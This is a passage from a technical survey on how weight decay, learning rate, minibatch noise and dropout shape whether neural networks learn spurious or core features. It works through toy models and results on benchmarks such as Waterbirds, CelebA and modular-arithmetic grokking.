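The strong penalty lowered worst-group test accuracy under ordinary training and raised it under group DRO. The reason is that with the standard penalty, both methods fit nearly every training image, including the counterexamples. A network can do this by using the background for most images and memorizing the 56 waterbirds on land as exceptions, which doesn't help it classify new waterbirds on land. Group DRO minimizes the training loss of the worst group, so it has little left to reduce once every group's loss is close to zero.

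Strong weight decay keeps the network from memorizing exceptions. Ordinary training then leaves high error on the smallest groups, because they contribute little to the average loss. Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group, so the network has to learn features that work for every group.

The two-feature model reproduces this reversal. Its two groups have losses of (1 − a − s)² and (1 − a + s)², and any reliance on the spurious feature raises the loss of one group. Group DRO therefore sets s = 0 and a = 1/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, the model outputs 0.5 on every example and classifies them all correctly, while ordinary training at the same λ gets the counterexamples wrong.

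Early stopping had much the same effect as the strong penalty. After one pass through the Waterbirds training data, worst-group test accuracy was 6.7% under ordinary training and 86.0% under group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 25.0% and 88.3%. In the two-feature model, the first step of ordinary training from zero weights increases the spurious feature's contribution 8.1 times as much as the core feature's, so stopping early also favors the larger feature.

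The L2 penalty failed on the third task, MultiNLI, in which the network decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalties between 0.01 and 10 on the language model BERT, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. Early stopping raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% but left ordinary training at about 66%. Limiting how closely the network fits its training data can therefore help group DRO even where an L2 penalty doesn't.

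The learning rate also confounds the comparison between standard and strong penalties, because it can affect which features a network uses. To keep training stable with the strong penalty, the researchers lowered the learning rate by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA. The comparison between ordinary training and group DRO at the same penalty doesn't have this problem.

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group had a gap of 15.4 percentage points between training and test accuracy, compared with 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,500, so training concentrates more on small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

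A simpler method, showing the network the same number of examples from each group, did almost as well on images. With settings chosen for the worst group, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ordinary training's 66.4%.

### Learning a feature and using it

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that networks trained in the ordinary way mostly do learn what birds look like, but give this information too little weight. They kept all the layers of a trained network except the last, and trained a new last layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of examples from each group.

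On Waterbirds, replacing the last layer raised the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 68.8% to 91.1%. Group DRO scored 90.6% before the replacement and about 90% after it. Across six image and text data sets, no specialized method beat ordinary training by more than one or two percentage points once both had a new last layer. Group DRO's advantage therefore comes mainly from how the last layer weighs the features rather than from better features.

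Much of the effect of weight decay is also in the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues trained networks on four image data sets with a range of weight decay strengths. Before they replaced the last layer, some weight decay generally improved accuracy on the worst group. On CelebA, networks without weight decay scored about five percentage points below the best setting. After they replaced the last layer, the networks without weight decay scored highest on CelebA and close to the best on most of the other data sets. Weight decay seemed to improve the features themselves only on satellite images.

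The benefit before retraining seems to conflict with the fall from 60.0% to 21.3% in the earlier study. One possible explanation, which neither group tested, is that the effect reverses as the penalty grows. Moderate weight decay may make a network less likely to memorize counterexamples while still letting it fit them with the core feature, whereas very strong weight decay stops it from fitting them.

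Waterbirds may also be an unusually easy test of feature learning. Izmailov and colleagues took a network trained only on other photographs and trained a new last layer on Waterbirds, which gave 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the rest of the network on Waterbirds raised this only to 92.9%, so the network had already learned most of what it needed from the other photographs.

A network without that advantage may not learn the core feature at all, and a new last layer can't recover information that the earlier layers don't contain. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyzes a task in which the core rule depends on a combination of two inputs and the spurious feature is simpler. It proves that the spurious feature competes with the core rule during training and eventually suppresses it.

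Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, also found that the last layer plays a large role in a network's reliance on spurious features. They trained some parts of a network on data with a spurious feature and other parts on clean data. In networks pretrained on other photographs, a last layer trained on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the errors that the spurious feature caused.

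They then tried to reduce these errors by making weight decay ten times stronger or weaker in selected layers. Their measurements of the shortcut's location explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in how well this worked, compared with 36% to 54% for changes to the learning rate. Knowing which layers encoded the shortcut therefore gave little guidance on where to adjust weight decay.

Weight decay can also matter when developers tell a network which parts of an image to ignore. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares methods that use masks to mark the irrelevant parts. In a sweep that varied weight decay and the share of images with masks separately, the accuracy of four methods depended on weight decay but not on that share. For another method, weight decay made no difference when no images had masks. The main experiments had increased weight decay along with the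 share of images with masks, so some of the apparent benefit of more masks may have come from weight decay.

### A theory that weight decay removes shortcuts

Truong and Truong (2026), in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, make the opposite prediction to the two-feature model. They extend the formula for the delay in grokking to networks that first learn a shortcut:

delay ∝ (1/ηλ) · log(V_sc/V_st)

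V_sc is the squared norm of the weights when the network relies on the shortcut, and V_st is the squared norm when it uses the intended features. The theory predicts that networks keep using the shortcut under weak weight decay, stop using it after a delay under moderate weight decay, and fail to learn under strong weight decay.

This requires the shortcut to have the larger norm. The paper assumes this in its formal definition, but says the shortcut has the smaller norm when it explains why networks learn shortcuts first and when it discusses language models. If the shortcut's norm were smaller, the logarithm would be negative and weight decay would favor the shortcut.

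Neither spurious nor core features always require smaller squared weights. In the two-feature model, producing an output of 1 from the spurious feature alone requires a squared weight of 1/9, while the core feature requires 1. But with more than nine core features of size 1 that all agree, the network could spread the output over them with a sum of squared weights below 1/9. To justify its assumption, the paper similarly argues that intended features are spread over many weights. Whether this is true of a given task has to be measured.

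The proof also doesn't show why the network switches from the shortcut to another feature. It assumes that the loss gradient is zero while the network relies on the shortcut, so weight decay shrinks all the weights by the same factor. This determines how long the norm takes to fall to a given level, but it doesn't make the network switch.

The main experiment used small photographs of ten kinds of object, with a colored border around each image. In training, the border had the color assigned to that kind of object 95% of the time. Truong and Truong then tested a six-layer network on images without borders.

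| Weight decay | λ | Accuracy without borders |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.001–0.01 | 58–69% |
| Moderate | 0.05–0.3 | 55–58% |
| Strong | 0.5–1.0 | 26–44% |

The paper presents the sweep as support for the theory and states that accuracy peaks at moderate weight decay, but its own figures show accuracy at least as high under weak weight decay. The sweep does confirm that strong weight decay prevents learning and that the norm shrinks more as λ increases. The predicted inverse relation between λ and the delay didn't appear.

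A larger network, ResNet18, gives better support. Its accuracy on images without borders was 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With batch normalization, it was 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7%. Accuracy peaked at moderate weight decay in both sweeps, but each tested only three values of λ. Moderate weight decay can also improve image recognition in general, and a test without borders can't separate this from reduced reliance on the border. Images with the wrong border color would be a better test. With group normalization, the network reached only 50.5% even though its norm fell by about as much, so a falling norm doesn't show that a network has abandoned a shortcut.

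With λ fixed at 0.1, accuracy on images without borders fell as the border color became more reliable in training. It was 78.2% when the color was right half the time, 74.8% at 80%, 58.5% at 95%, and 10.2%, close to chance for ten classes, when the color was always right. The last case fits the theory's assumptions best because it is the only one in which the border and the object each fit all the training data. Even in that case, weight decay didn't shift the network from relying on the border to relying on the object within 200 epochs.

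Stronger weight decay also did not help on the standard data sets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3% as λ rose from 0.0001 to 1. This network was small and had not been pretrained on other images, which may explain why it did much worse than the ResNet50. On a CelebA task where the network had to recognize smiles, with blond hair as the spurious feature, worst-group accuracy fell slightly, from 89.1% at λ = 0.001 to 87.0% at λ = 1.

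Truong and Truong attribute these failures to the lack of a clear difference in norm between the two solutions. That may be right, but they measured this difference on the same tasks it is meant to explain. To be useful in practice, the measure would have to identify in advance the tasks on which weight decay helps.

### Finding the intended rule and then losing it

A network may also learn the intended rule and then lose it. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers to decide whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. A shortcut, checking only whether the largest number is odd or even, gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples.

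With λ = 0.1, 23 of 30 two-layer networks reached 100% accuracy on counterexamples at some point. With λ = 0.4, 21 of 30 did, but 15 of those later went back to relying almost entirely on the shortcut, and only six kept the intended rule. Chou and Hoang conclude that networks with stronger weight decay could find the rule but not keep it. This fits the two-feature model, in which a strong enough penalty means that the total loss, including the penalty, is lower when the network doesn't fit a minority of the examples.

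The experiment also complicates the usual advice to balance the groups. When the shortcut was right only half the time, which made it useless, none of the 30 networks learned the intended rule at λ = 0.1. Chou and Hoang suggest that a useful shortcut quickly reduces the loss on most examples, so the gradient from the counterexamples dominates. At the end of training with the 90% shortcut, that gradient was about 17 times as large as that from the other examples. But one-layer networks showed the opposite pattern. Up to a third of them learned the rule from balanced data, and almost none did when the shortcut worked 90% of the time. They may have been too small to use the stronger signal from the counterexamples.

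### Penalizing outputs instead of weights

Large gradients from counterexamples help only if the training data contains counterexamples. Without them, an easy feature can prevent a network from learning others, because the gradient shrinks as the network becomes confident. Pezeshki and colleagues call this gradient starvation in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). With two classes, if the correct logit exceeds the other by z, the gradient of the cross-entropy has size 1/(1 + eᶻ). This is 0.5 at z = 0, 0.018 at z = 4 and 0.0003 at z = 8.

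One experiment used points in two crescent shapes, one for each class. When a narrow gap allowed a network to separate the classes by horizontal position alone, it ignored vertical position and drew a boundary very close to the points. Weight decay, dropout, batch normalization, a different optimizer and longer training did not change this.

Their alternative, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with one on the logits, ŷ:

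L = L_CE + (λ/2)‖ŷ‖²

The penalty stops the network from becoming ever more confident based on one feature. For each example, the combined loss is lowest where 1/(1 + eᶻ) = λz, so z is about 3.4 at λ = 0.01 and 1.6 at λ = 0.1. With the penalty, the network learned a curved boundary on the crescents that used both directions and stayed further from the points. Pezeshki and colleagues also prove that the penalty removes the interference between features, but their proof covers only very wide networks whose internal features barely change during training.

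In the two-feature model, this penalty behaves differently from weight decay. Every example has the same ideal output, z. If the training data contains any counterexamples, the model can output z on all examples only if a + s = z and a − s = z. This means s = 0, so the best solution uses only the core feature, however strong the penalty is. If the features always agree, the only condition is a + s = z, and the penalty doesn't depend on how much each feature contributes. Gradient descent from zero weights would then still take 90% of the output from the spurious feature. A real network could also reach the ideal output on counterexamples by memorizing them.

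Pezeshki and colleagues point out that gradient starvation, in which a network ignores weaker features, can prevent overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable after training. Spectral decoupling is therefore useful mainly when developers have reason to distrust the feature a network learns first.

Other researchers have since applied the method elsewhere. *Improved Multi-label Classification under Temporal Concept Drift* (2022) adapts it to documents with many possible labels, where the data changes over time. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) uses it on medical images, with values of λ from 0.000001 to 0.1. It also uses a version that pulls the logits towards a chosen value instead of zero, with separate settings for each class. In one experiment, the researchers chose this version's four settings using the test data, so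 its score there probably overstates how well it would do on new images.

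## Learning rate and gradient noise

Weight decay selects among fitting solutions by penalizing large weights. The learning rate adds no penalty, but it can also affect which solution a network learns, because training with large steps can't settle where the loss curves sharply. Noise from minibatches (the random subsets of examples used for each step) further lowers the maximum curvature at which training can settle. In experiments on data with spurious features, larger learning rates often made networks rely more on the core feature, though probably not only because they rule out sharply curved solutions.

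### Why large steps rule out some solutions

Near a minimum at w = 0, the loss for a single weight is approximately L = (h/2)w², where h is the curvature. Its slope is hw, so one step of gradient descent gives:

w ← w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w

The weight approaches the minimum only if 1 − ηh lies between −1 and 1, which requires h < 2/η. At η = 0.1, the limit is 20. If h is 15, each step multiplies the weight by −0.5, so it overshoots the minimum but gets closer. If h is 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, and it moves further away. In a network with many weights, the limit applies to the greatest curvature in any direction, called the sharpness.

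This limit can select a solution only if the solutions differ in sharpness. In the linear two-feature model of the previous section they don't, because the curvature is the same for all weights. Things change if each weight is the product of two others, as in a simple two-layer network:

output = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂

Suppose again that the core feature x₁ has size 1, the spurious feature x₂ has size 3, and the two always agree. If the loss is half the squared error, the sharpness at a perfect fit is u₁² + v₁² + 9(u₂² + v₂²). The table compares three fitting solutions in which u = v for each feature.

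| Source of the output | Sum of squared weights | Sharpness | Learning rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Half from each | 1.33 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Spurious feature only | 0.67 | 6 | 0.33 |

Weight decay favors the spurious feature here because that feature needs smaller weights. A large learning rate favors the core feature instead, without any penalty or counterexample. At η = 0.4, a model that starts close to the spurious solution oscillates instead of settling there. The oscillations make the core feature grow by about 4% every two steps at first, and they die out once the core feature supplies about a quarter of the output.

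The result depends on the spurious feature being larger than the core feature. If the core feature had size 3 instead, the same limit would work against it.

The limit matters in ordinary training too. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (Saether, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when each step uses the full dataset, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. The loss rises on some steps but keeps falling overall.

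Training on minibatches tightens the limit on curvature. Suppose the loss has curvature 16 along a weight for one training example and 0 for another, for an average of 8. At η = 0.2, full-batch descent multiplies the weight's offset from the minimum by −0.6 at each step, so it converges. Training on one randomly chosen example at a time multiplies the offset by −2.2 about half the time and leaves it unchanged otherwise, so the weight moves away from the minimum. Gradient noise can therefore drive a network out of a solution that is sharp for only some examples, even if the average loss is flat enough for full-batch descent to converge.

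### Large learning rates and spurious features

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested the effect of the learning rate on several kinds of data:

- Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits whose color usually indicates the digit.
- Double MNIST shows two digits side by side. The left one determines the label, and a brighter one on the right usually matches it.
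- MNIST-CIFAR pairs a photograph of an object with a digit that usually indicates the type of object.
- In the parity task, the label depends on whether a long list of bits contains an odd number of ones. A shorter list usually gives the same answer.

Counterexamples made up 2.5% of the training data for the first two and 10% for the others. The researchers then tested the networks on data in which the spurious feature was unrelated to the label. With ten classes, a network that used only the spurious feature would score about 10%.

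| Data | Network | Learning rates | Lowest and highest test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Fully connected | 0.001–0.5 | 72.7%, 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3%, 91.5% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0%, 95.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2%, 47.5% |
| Parity | Fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3%, 85.7% |

These accuracies are the lowest and highest in each sweep, not necessarily those at the lowest and highest learning rates, but accuracy generally rose with the rate. The researchers ended each sweep where training diverged or accuracy dropped sharply, so raising the rate helps only up to a point. The benefit was larger in more expressive networks. On CelebA, a pretrained transformer's worst-group accuracy ranged only from 40.9% to 48.2%.

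Apart from the pretrained transformers, these networks trained without weight decay until they fitted every training example. The networks trained at low learning rates had therefore learned the counterexamples too, but in a way that didn't carry over to new ones. Training them for longer, until the loss was below 0.00001, hardly changed the results. This is good evidence that the learning rate affected which solution, or mixture of solutions, the networks learned, and not just how long they took to learn it.

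Barsbey and colleagues also varied other settings one at a time in a ResNet18. The table gives the best accuracy in each sweep.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST | Double MNIST | MNIST-CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 92.2% | 96.4% | 47.5% |
| Batch size | 90.3% | 96.6% | 46.2% |
| Momentum | 91.2% | 95.7% | 46.4% |
| L2 penalty | 89.7% | 97.1% | 47.1% |
| Focal loss, which emphasizes hard examples | 91.8% | 95.9% | 40.4% |
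| ASAM, which searches for flat minima | 91.0% | 95.8% | 34.1% |
| L2 penalty with a high learning rate | 94.3% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

A high learning rate did consistently well, but its advantage in accuracy was small, and the L2 penalty beat it on Double MNIST. The paper's stronger claim is that high rates produce networks that are both this accurate and easy to compress. Batch size and momentum aren't fully independent alternatives to the learning rate, because smaller batches add gradient noise, as higher learning rates do, and momentum makes each gradient move the weights further.

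The benefit of the L2 penalty is consistent with the earlier suggestion that weight decay can help as long as the network still fits the counterexamples.

### Confident mistakes on counterexamples

Sharpness alone doesn't explain these results well. ASAM looks for flat minima directly, yet its best accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR was 13 percentage points below that of the learning-rate sweep. Barsbey and colleagues propose a different mechanism, which relies on the cross-entropy loss:

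1. The network learns the spurious feature first because it is easier.
2. A large learning rate makes the weights and logits grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in this feature.
3. It is then confidently wrong on counterexamples, which come to dominate the gradient.
4. The resulting large updates disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the spurious feature.

The third step follows from the shape of the loss. Suppose there are two classes, 2.5% of the examples are counterexamples, and the network's logit for the answer suggested by the spurious feature exceeds the other logit by z.

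| Logit lead (z) | Loss when the features agree | Loss on a counterexample | Counterexamples' share of the gradient on the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 4.02 | 58% |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 8.00 | 99% |

With a small learning rate, the network can memorize the counterexamples before it becomes this confident, and so keep relying on the spurious feature. Consistent with this, test accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from counterexamples during training. The researchers did not vary this share while holding the learning rate fixed, so the evidence is only correlational.

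The mechanism applies only to spurious features that are easier to learn than the core feature but sometimes wrong in training. If the background always matches the bird, the network makes no confident mistakes to learn from. The experiments also assume that the core feature predicts the training labels perfectly, so they don't cover cases like the surgical ink.

Ordinary image data may contain rare counterexamples that nobody has labeled as such. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, networks trained at high learning rates were more accurate and relied less on backgrounds, judging by maps of which pixels influenced the answer. This evidence is less direct than testing on counterexamples.

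Barsbey and colleagues credit Li, Wei and Ma with some of the earliest evidence, from 2019, that large and small learning rates lead networks to learn qualitatively different features. That work addressed ordinary generalization, not spurious features. Later research suggested that large rates matter most early in training, and an experiment by Barsbey and colleagues supports this. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, starting at a rate of 0.1 and lowering it to 0.001 at different times. Networks that had the high rate for about the first 1,000 steps gained almost all of its benefit.

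### Two theories about gradient descent and shortcuts

Two theoretical papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether minibatch training favors core features. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) concludes that it does and that full-batch descent favors shortcuts.

They treat each training example as a player with two strategies, pushing the network towards the core feature or towards the shortcut. An example's payoff is how much its own loss falls. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and occasionally an example switches at random. With illustrative values for how far each part of the network has trained, the theory's formula gives these payoffs:

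| Example's strategy | Update favors the core feature | Update favors the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Core | 1.05 | −0.53 |
| Shortcut | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Every example gets its highest payoff when all of them push towards the core feature. But in full-batch training, each payoff depends on the average over the whole dataset, and the core strategy has the higher payoff only once about 62% of the examples use it, so random switches are more likely to move the population from core to shortcut than back. With minibatches, a few core examples can end up in the same batch by chance. If they fill it, their payoff is 1.05, compared with 0.65 for shortcut examples in other batches, so the core strategy can spread even if few examples use it at first.

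The proof makes strong assumptions. The network must already have separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut, and the loss must be squared error. The result also describes the limit of unlimited training with very rare random switches, and a lucky batch might take far longer to occur than any real training run lasts.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a two-class version of Colored MNIST in which color matched the label 90% of the time. Accuracy was 97.10% with full batches and 98.06% with batches of 128. Color still usually matched the label in the test data, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from images where it didn't. Networks trained with smaller batches also relied less on color, according to a separate measure based on pairs of images for which color and digit disagree. Noise in the images themselves made networks rely on color more.

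*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves the apparently conflicting result. Each input is a list of d values, all 1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ, and neither predicts it alone. The third value is the spurious feature, which usually equals the label. It therefore gives the network a useful gradient from the start, and the weights on it grow exponentially. Once the network is confident on most examples, it hardly learns the rule based on the first two values, as in gradient starvation. Accuracy on examples where the spurious feature differs from the label approaches zero as d increases, even after as many training examples as the network would need to learn the rule without the spurious feature.

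This proof requires the share of counterexamples, r, to shrink faster than 1/log d. In simulations with a large enough constant share, several neurons did learn the core rule later, although the network also kept the spurious feature. The paper explains this with a simplified one-neuron model. The spurious feature stops growing when its logit lead reaches log((1 − r)/r), because the pull from counterexamples then balances the pull from the other examples. From that point, the core rule grows at the rate:

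2r(1 − r) · log((1 − r)/r)

The rate is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are counterexamples, 0.091 at 1% and 0.014 at 0.1%. If the core rule starts with a strength of 0.01, it takes about 5 times as long to overtake the spurious feature at 1% as at 10%, and about 32 times as long at 0.1%. Suppression is temporary in this model, but a training run could easily end before the core rule overtakes the spurious feature.

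The two theories are compatible because they describe different cases. The XOR proof uses minibatches large enough to keep gradient noise low, so in this respect it resembles full-batch training. It also covers the period in which the network first forms its features, which the game theory assumes is already over. The proof still rules out the general claim that minibatch training favors core features. Neither paper shows whether smaller, noisier batches would lead the network to learn the core rule in the XOR task.

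### Why learning rate and weight decay can't be judged separately

With weight decay, an update made k steps ago still contributes (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of its original size to the weights. At η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, an update from 10,000 steps ago retains 37% of its size. Doubling η reduces this to 14% and lowers the limit on sharpness from 20 to 10. A sweep over learning rates at a fixed λ therefore changes both how long old updates last and how sharp a solution the network can settle in. The first effect depends on the product ηλ, which also roughly determined where grokking began in the map of 7,560 networks.

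The two settings are even harder to separate in layers with batch normalization, where the effective learning rate depends on η/‖w‖². Each gradient step makes the weights slightly longer, and weight decay makes them shorter. If g is the size of the gradient when ‖w‖ = 1, the two effects balance when:

η²g²/‖w‖² = 2ηλ‖w‖², so η/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ)/g

Once training reaches this balance, multiplying either λ or η by four doubles the effective learning rate, while doubling one and halving the other leaves it unchanged.

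An experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this account of weight decay. On CIFAR-100, weight decay raised the accuracy of a ResNet32 from 73.6% to 77.7%. Without weight decay, the growing weights cut the effective learning rate to a tenth within 50 epochs. The researchers then trained a network without weight decay but rescaled its weights after each epoch so that their norms matched those of the network trained with it. Each rescaling left the network's predictions unchanged but restored the effective learning rate, and the accuracy gap almost disappeared.

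This also complicates the earlier Waterbirds comparison. Sagawa and colleagues made the L2 penalty 10,000 times stronger and the learning rate 100 times smaller, so the product ηλ rose by a factor of 100. At balance, the effective learning rate in normalized layers would have been ten times higher, despite the lower nominal rate. Their runs may have been too short to reach this balance, and the last layer has no normalization, so the net effect is hard to predict.

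For the single weight above, weight decay lowers the limit on sharpness from 2/η to 2/η − λ, which is usually a negligible difference. At η = 0.02 and λ = 0.02, the limit falls from 100 to 99.98. But when Saether and colleagues trained a small fully connected network with these settings on 5,000 photographs, its sharpness settled at about 80. Individual steps still often increased the loss, so training was not stable in the usual sense despite the lower sharpness.

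They attribute this to weight decay shrinking all the weights together. If that also reduces the sharpness, strong enough weight decay can cancel the tendency of training to increase it. In their convolutional networks, weight decay was too weak to do this, so sharpness still reached about 2/η and weight decay mainly damped the oscillations around that level. In both kinds of network, it also slowed the initial rise, so a short run could understate the final sharpness. These experiments used only small networks and full-batch gradient descent, and they didn't test which features the networks relied on.

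Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, prove for a class of models that weight decay still influences which solution training favors after λ is set to zero. For example, in a model that depends on the product of two weights, uv, training with very small steps and no weight decay never changes the difference u² − v². Weight decay shrinks this difference, which then stays at its new value when λ returns to zero. Two runs that end with the same η and λ can therefore favor different solutions because one of them used weight decay earlier.

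## Dropout

Dropout adds random noise instead of an explicit penalty, but in a linear model the noise has the same average effect as a penalty on how much each input contributes to the output. This penalty encourages the model to use both a core feature and a spurious one, so it doesn't stop the model from using the spurious one. Most experiments on real networks concern memorization, where dropout can favor a general rule. Dropout didn't help in the few that involve spurious features.

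### The penalty in a linear model

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) proposed dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units. In a linear model, the effect of dropout has an exact formula.

Suppose the model outputs Σ wᵢxᵢ. At each step, dropout multiplies each input by a random number mᵢ, which is 0 with probability q and 1/(1 − q) otherwise. This number has a mean of 1, which keeps the average output the same, and a variance of:

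(1 − q) · 1/(1 − q)² − 1 = q/(1 − q)

The expected squared error of a random output is the squared error of its mean plus its variance. Since dropout acts on each input independently, the variances add up:

expected (y − Σ mᵢwᵢxᵢ)² = (y − Σ wᵢxᵢ)² + q/(1 − q) · Σ wᵢ²xᵢ²

Averaging over the training examples gives the penalty:

q/(1 − q) · Σ wᵢ² · mean(xᵢ²)

*The Flip Side of the Reweighted Coin* (2021) expresses the same strength as 1/α − 1, where α = 1 − q is the probability of keeping an input.

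Dropout penalizes the square of each feature's contribution, wᵢxᵢ, so the feature's size makes no difference, whereas weight decay favors large features. *DropLasso* (2018) points out that the two penalties are equivalent if all features have the same norm. Rescaling inputs to a common size therefore removes weight decay's preference for large features.

### Dropout in the two-feature model

Suppose that the core and spurious features in the two-feature model always agree in training and that q = 0.5. If one feature supplies the whole output of 1, dropout turns this into 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the squared error is 1 either way. If each feature supplies half, the output is 0, 1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the average squared error is 0.5.

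With r = q/(1 − q), training minimizes:

(1 − a − s)² + r(a² + s²)

The solution is a = s = 1/(2 + r), which is 1/3 at q = 0.5. In the same situation, weight decay gave the spurious feature 90% of the output. But equal shares still fail on a counterexample, where the two contributions cancel and the output is zero.

If the features agree in only 95% of the training examples, the solution is:

a = (0.19 + r)/D and s = 0.9r/D, where D = (1 + r)² − 0.81

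| Dropout rate (q) | Core contribution (a) | Spurious contribution (s) | Output when the features agree | Output on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The model got the counterexamples right at every dropout rate, whereas weight decay made it get them wrong once λ exceeded about 0.24. However, dropout made the model use the spurious feature, which it ignored completely without dropout.

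At very high dropout rates, each feature's contribution becomes proportional to its correlation with the label, so the contributions here approach a ratio of 1 to 0.9. If the spurious feature predicted the training labels better than the core feature did, as the surgical ink may have done, strong dropout would favor the spurious feature.

Dropout also divides the output equally between individual inputs, so a concept that spans more inputs supplies more of the output. Suppose that every pixel of the bird and the background indicates the label perfectly. If the background covers four times as many pixels as the bird, it supplies 80% of the output.

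### Hidden units, attention and other losses

The derivation covers only dropout on the inputs of a linear model with squared loss. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager et al., 2013) treats the penalty as exact for linear regression and approximate for logistic regression, which uses cross-entropy loss. With two classes, the approximate penalty on each example includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the penalty does much less to make a confident model share the output between features.

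Dropout on hidden units differs in a more important way, because a network can copy a feature into many units. If 100 units detect the background and each contributes 0.01 to the output, their squared contributions sum to 0.01, the same as if 50 units detected the background and 50 detected the bird. A wide network can therefore reduce the effect of dropout by duplicating the proxy, without learning the core feature.

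This escape is harder when the hidden features are nearly fixed. *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout* (Zhang and Bottou, 2024) applies very high dropout rates to the representation in an already trained network, to retain features only weakly relevant to the new task. The paper also describes fine-tuning a large network on a comparatively small dataset as intrinsically linear, which would make the linear analysis more relevant to such fine-tuning than to training from scratch.

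Attention dropout randomly removes connections between positions. If a network copies a label from one matching example in the prompt, losing that connection removes the label. If it copies equally from three matching examples, dropout adds a third as much variance, because the variance is proportional to the sum of the squared contributions. Attention dropout should therefore favor spreading attention over several sources, but this doesn't determine whether the network will use the prompt or answers stored in its weights.

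### Memorized answers and general rules

The clearest evidence that dropout can change which solution a network learns comes from *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023). They trained two-layer networks with 500 hidden units on addition modulo 97, with some of the training labels replaced by random ones. A network can fit these corrupted labels only by memorizing them, because a general method for modular addition would give the true answers.

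In one case, the networks trained on half of all pairs, with 35% of the training labels corrupted. Without regularization, accuracy was close to 100% on both the training labels and the unseen pairs, so the networks had learned the general method and memorized about 1,650 exceptions. With enough dropout, they still answered unseen pairs correctly, but training accuracy settled near 65% because they also gave the true answers for the corrupted examples.

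Doshi and colleagues also found that the weights of neurons that carry out the general method repeat in regular waves, while those of memorizing neurons don't. Removing the least wavelike neurons from an unregularized network lowered accuracy on corrupted examples but not on unseen pairs. Removing the most wavelike ones had the opposite effect. Dropout greatly reduced the number of memorizing neurons and, at suitable rates, almost eliminated them. It therefore changed the mix of the two solutions, not just how long the network took to generalize.

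They attribute this to redundancy. The general method needs 49 frequencies, so a network with 500 units can have about ten units for each. Losing a few units leaves the method largely intact, whereas memorized answers lack this redundancy. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) provides related evidence. It applies dropout to trained networks as a test and finds that their outputs vary less as training progresses.

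The result depends heavily on the network:

- In the two-layer networks, which used a quadratic activation function, very high dropout left too few active units to memorize the labels or learn the general method. At q = 0.9, only about 50 of the 500 units are active at each step.
- Two-layer ReLU networks failed to learn even at moderate rates.
- Three-layer ReLU networks couldn't memorize most of the datasets even at a rate of 0.05, for reasons the researchers don't fully understand.
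- Rates above 0.1 didn't help transformers.
- On handwritten digits with corrupted labels, more dropout lowered both training and test accuracy, while weight decay improved generalization.

The benefit could become a disadvantage on a task with a proxy. For a network that relies on the background, the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set are exceptions, just like corrupted labels. Dropout might keep the network from memorizing them without getting it to learn the bird's features instead, much as a strong L2 penalty did under ordinary training. Doshi and colleagues' task can't be used to test this because it has no proxy.

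### Grokking with dropout instead of weight decay

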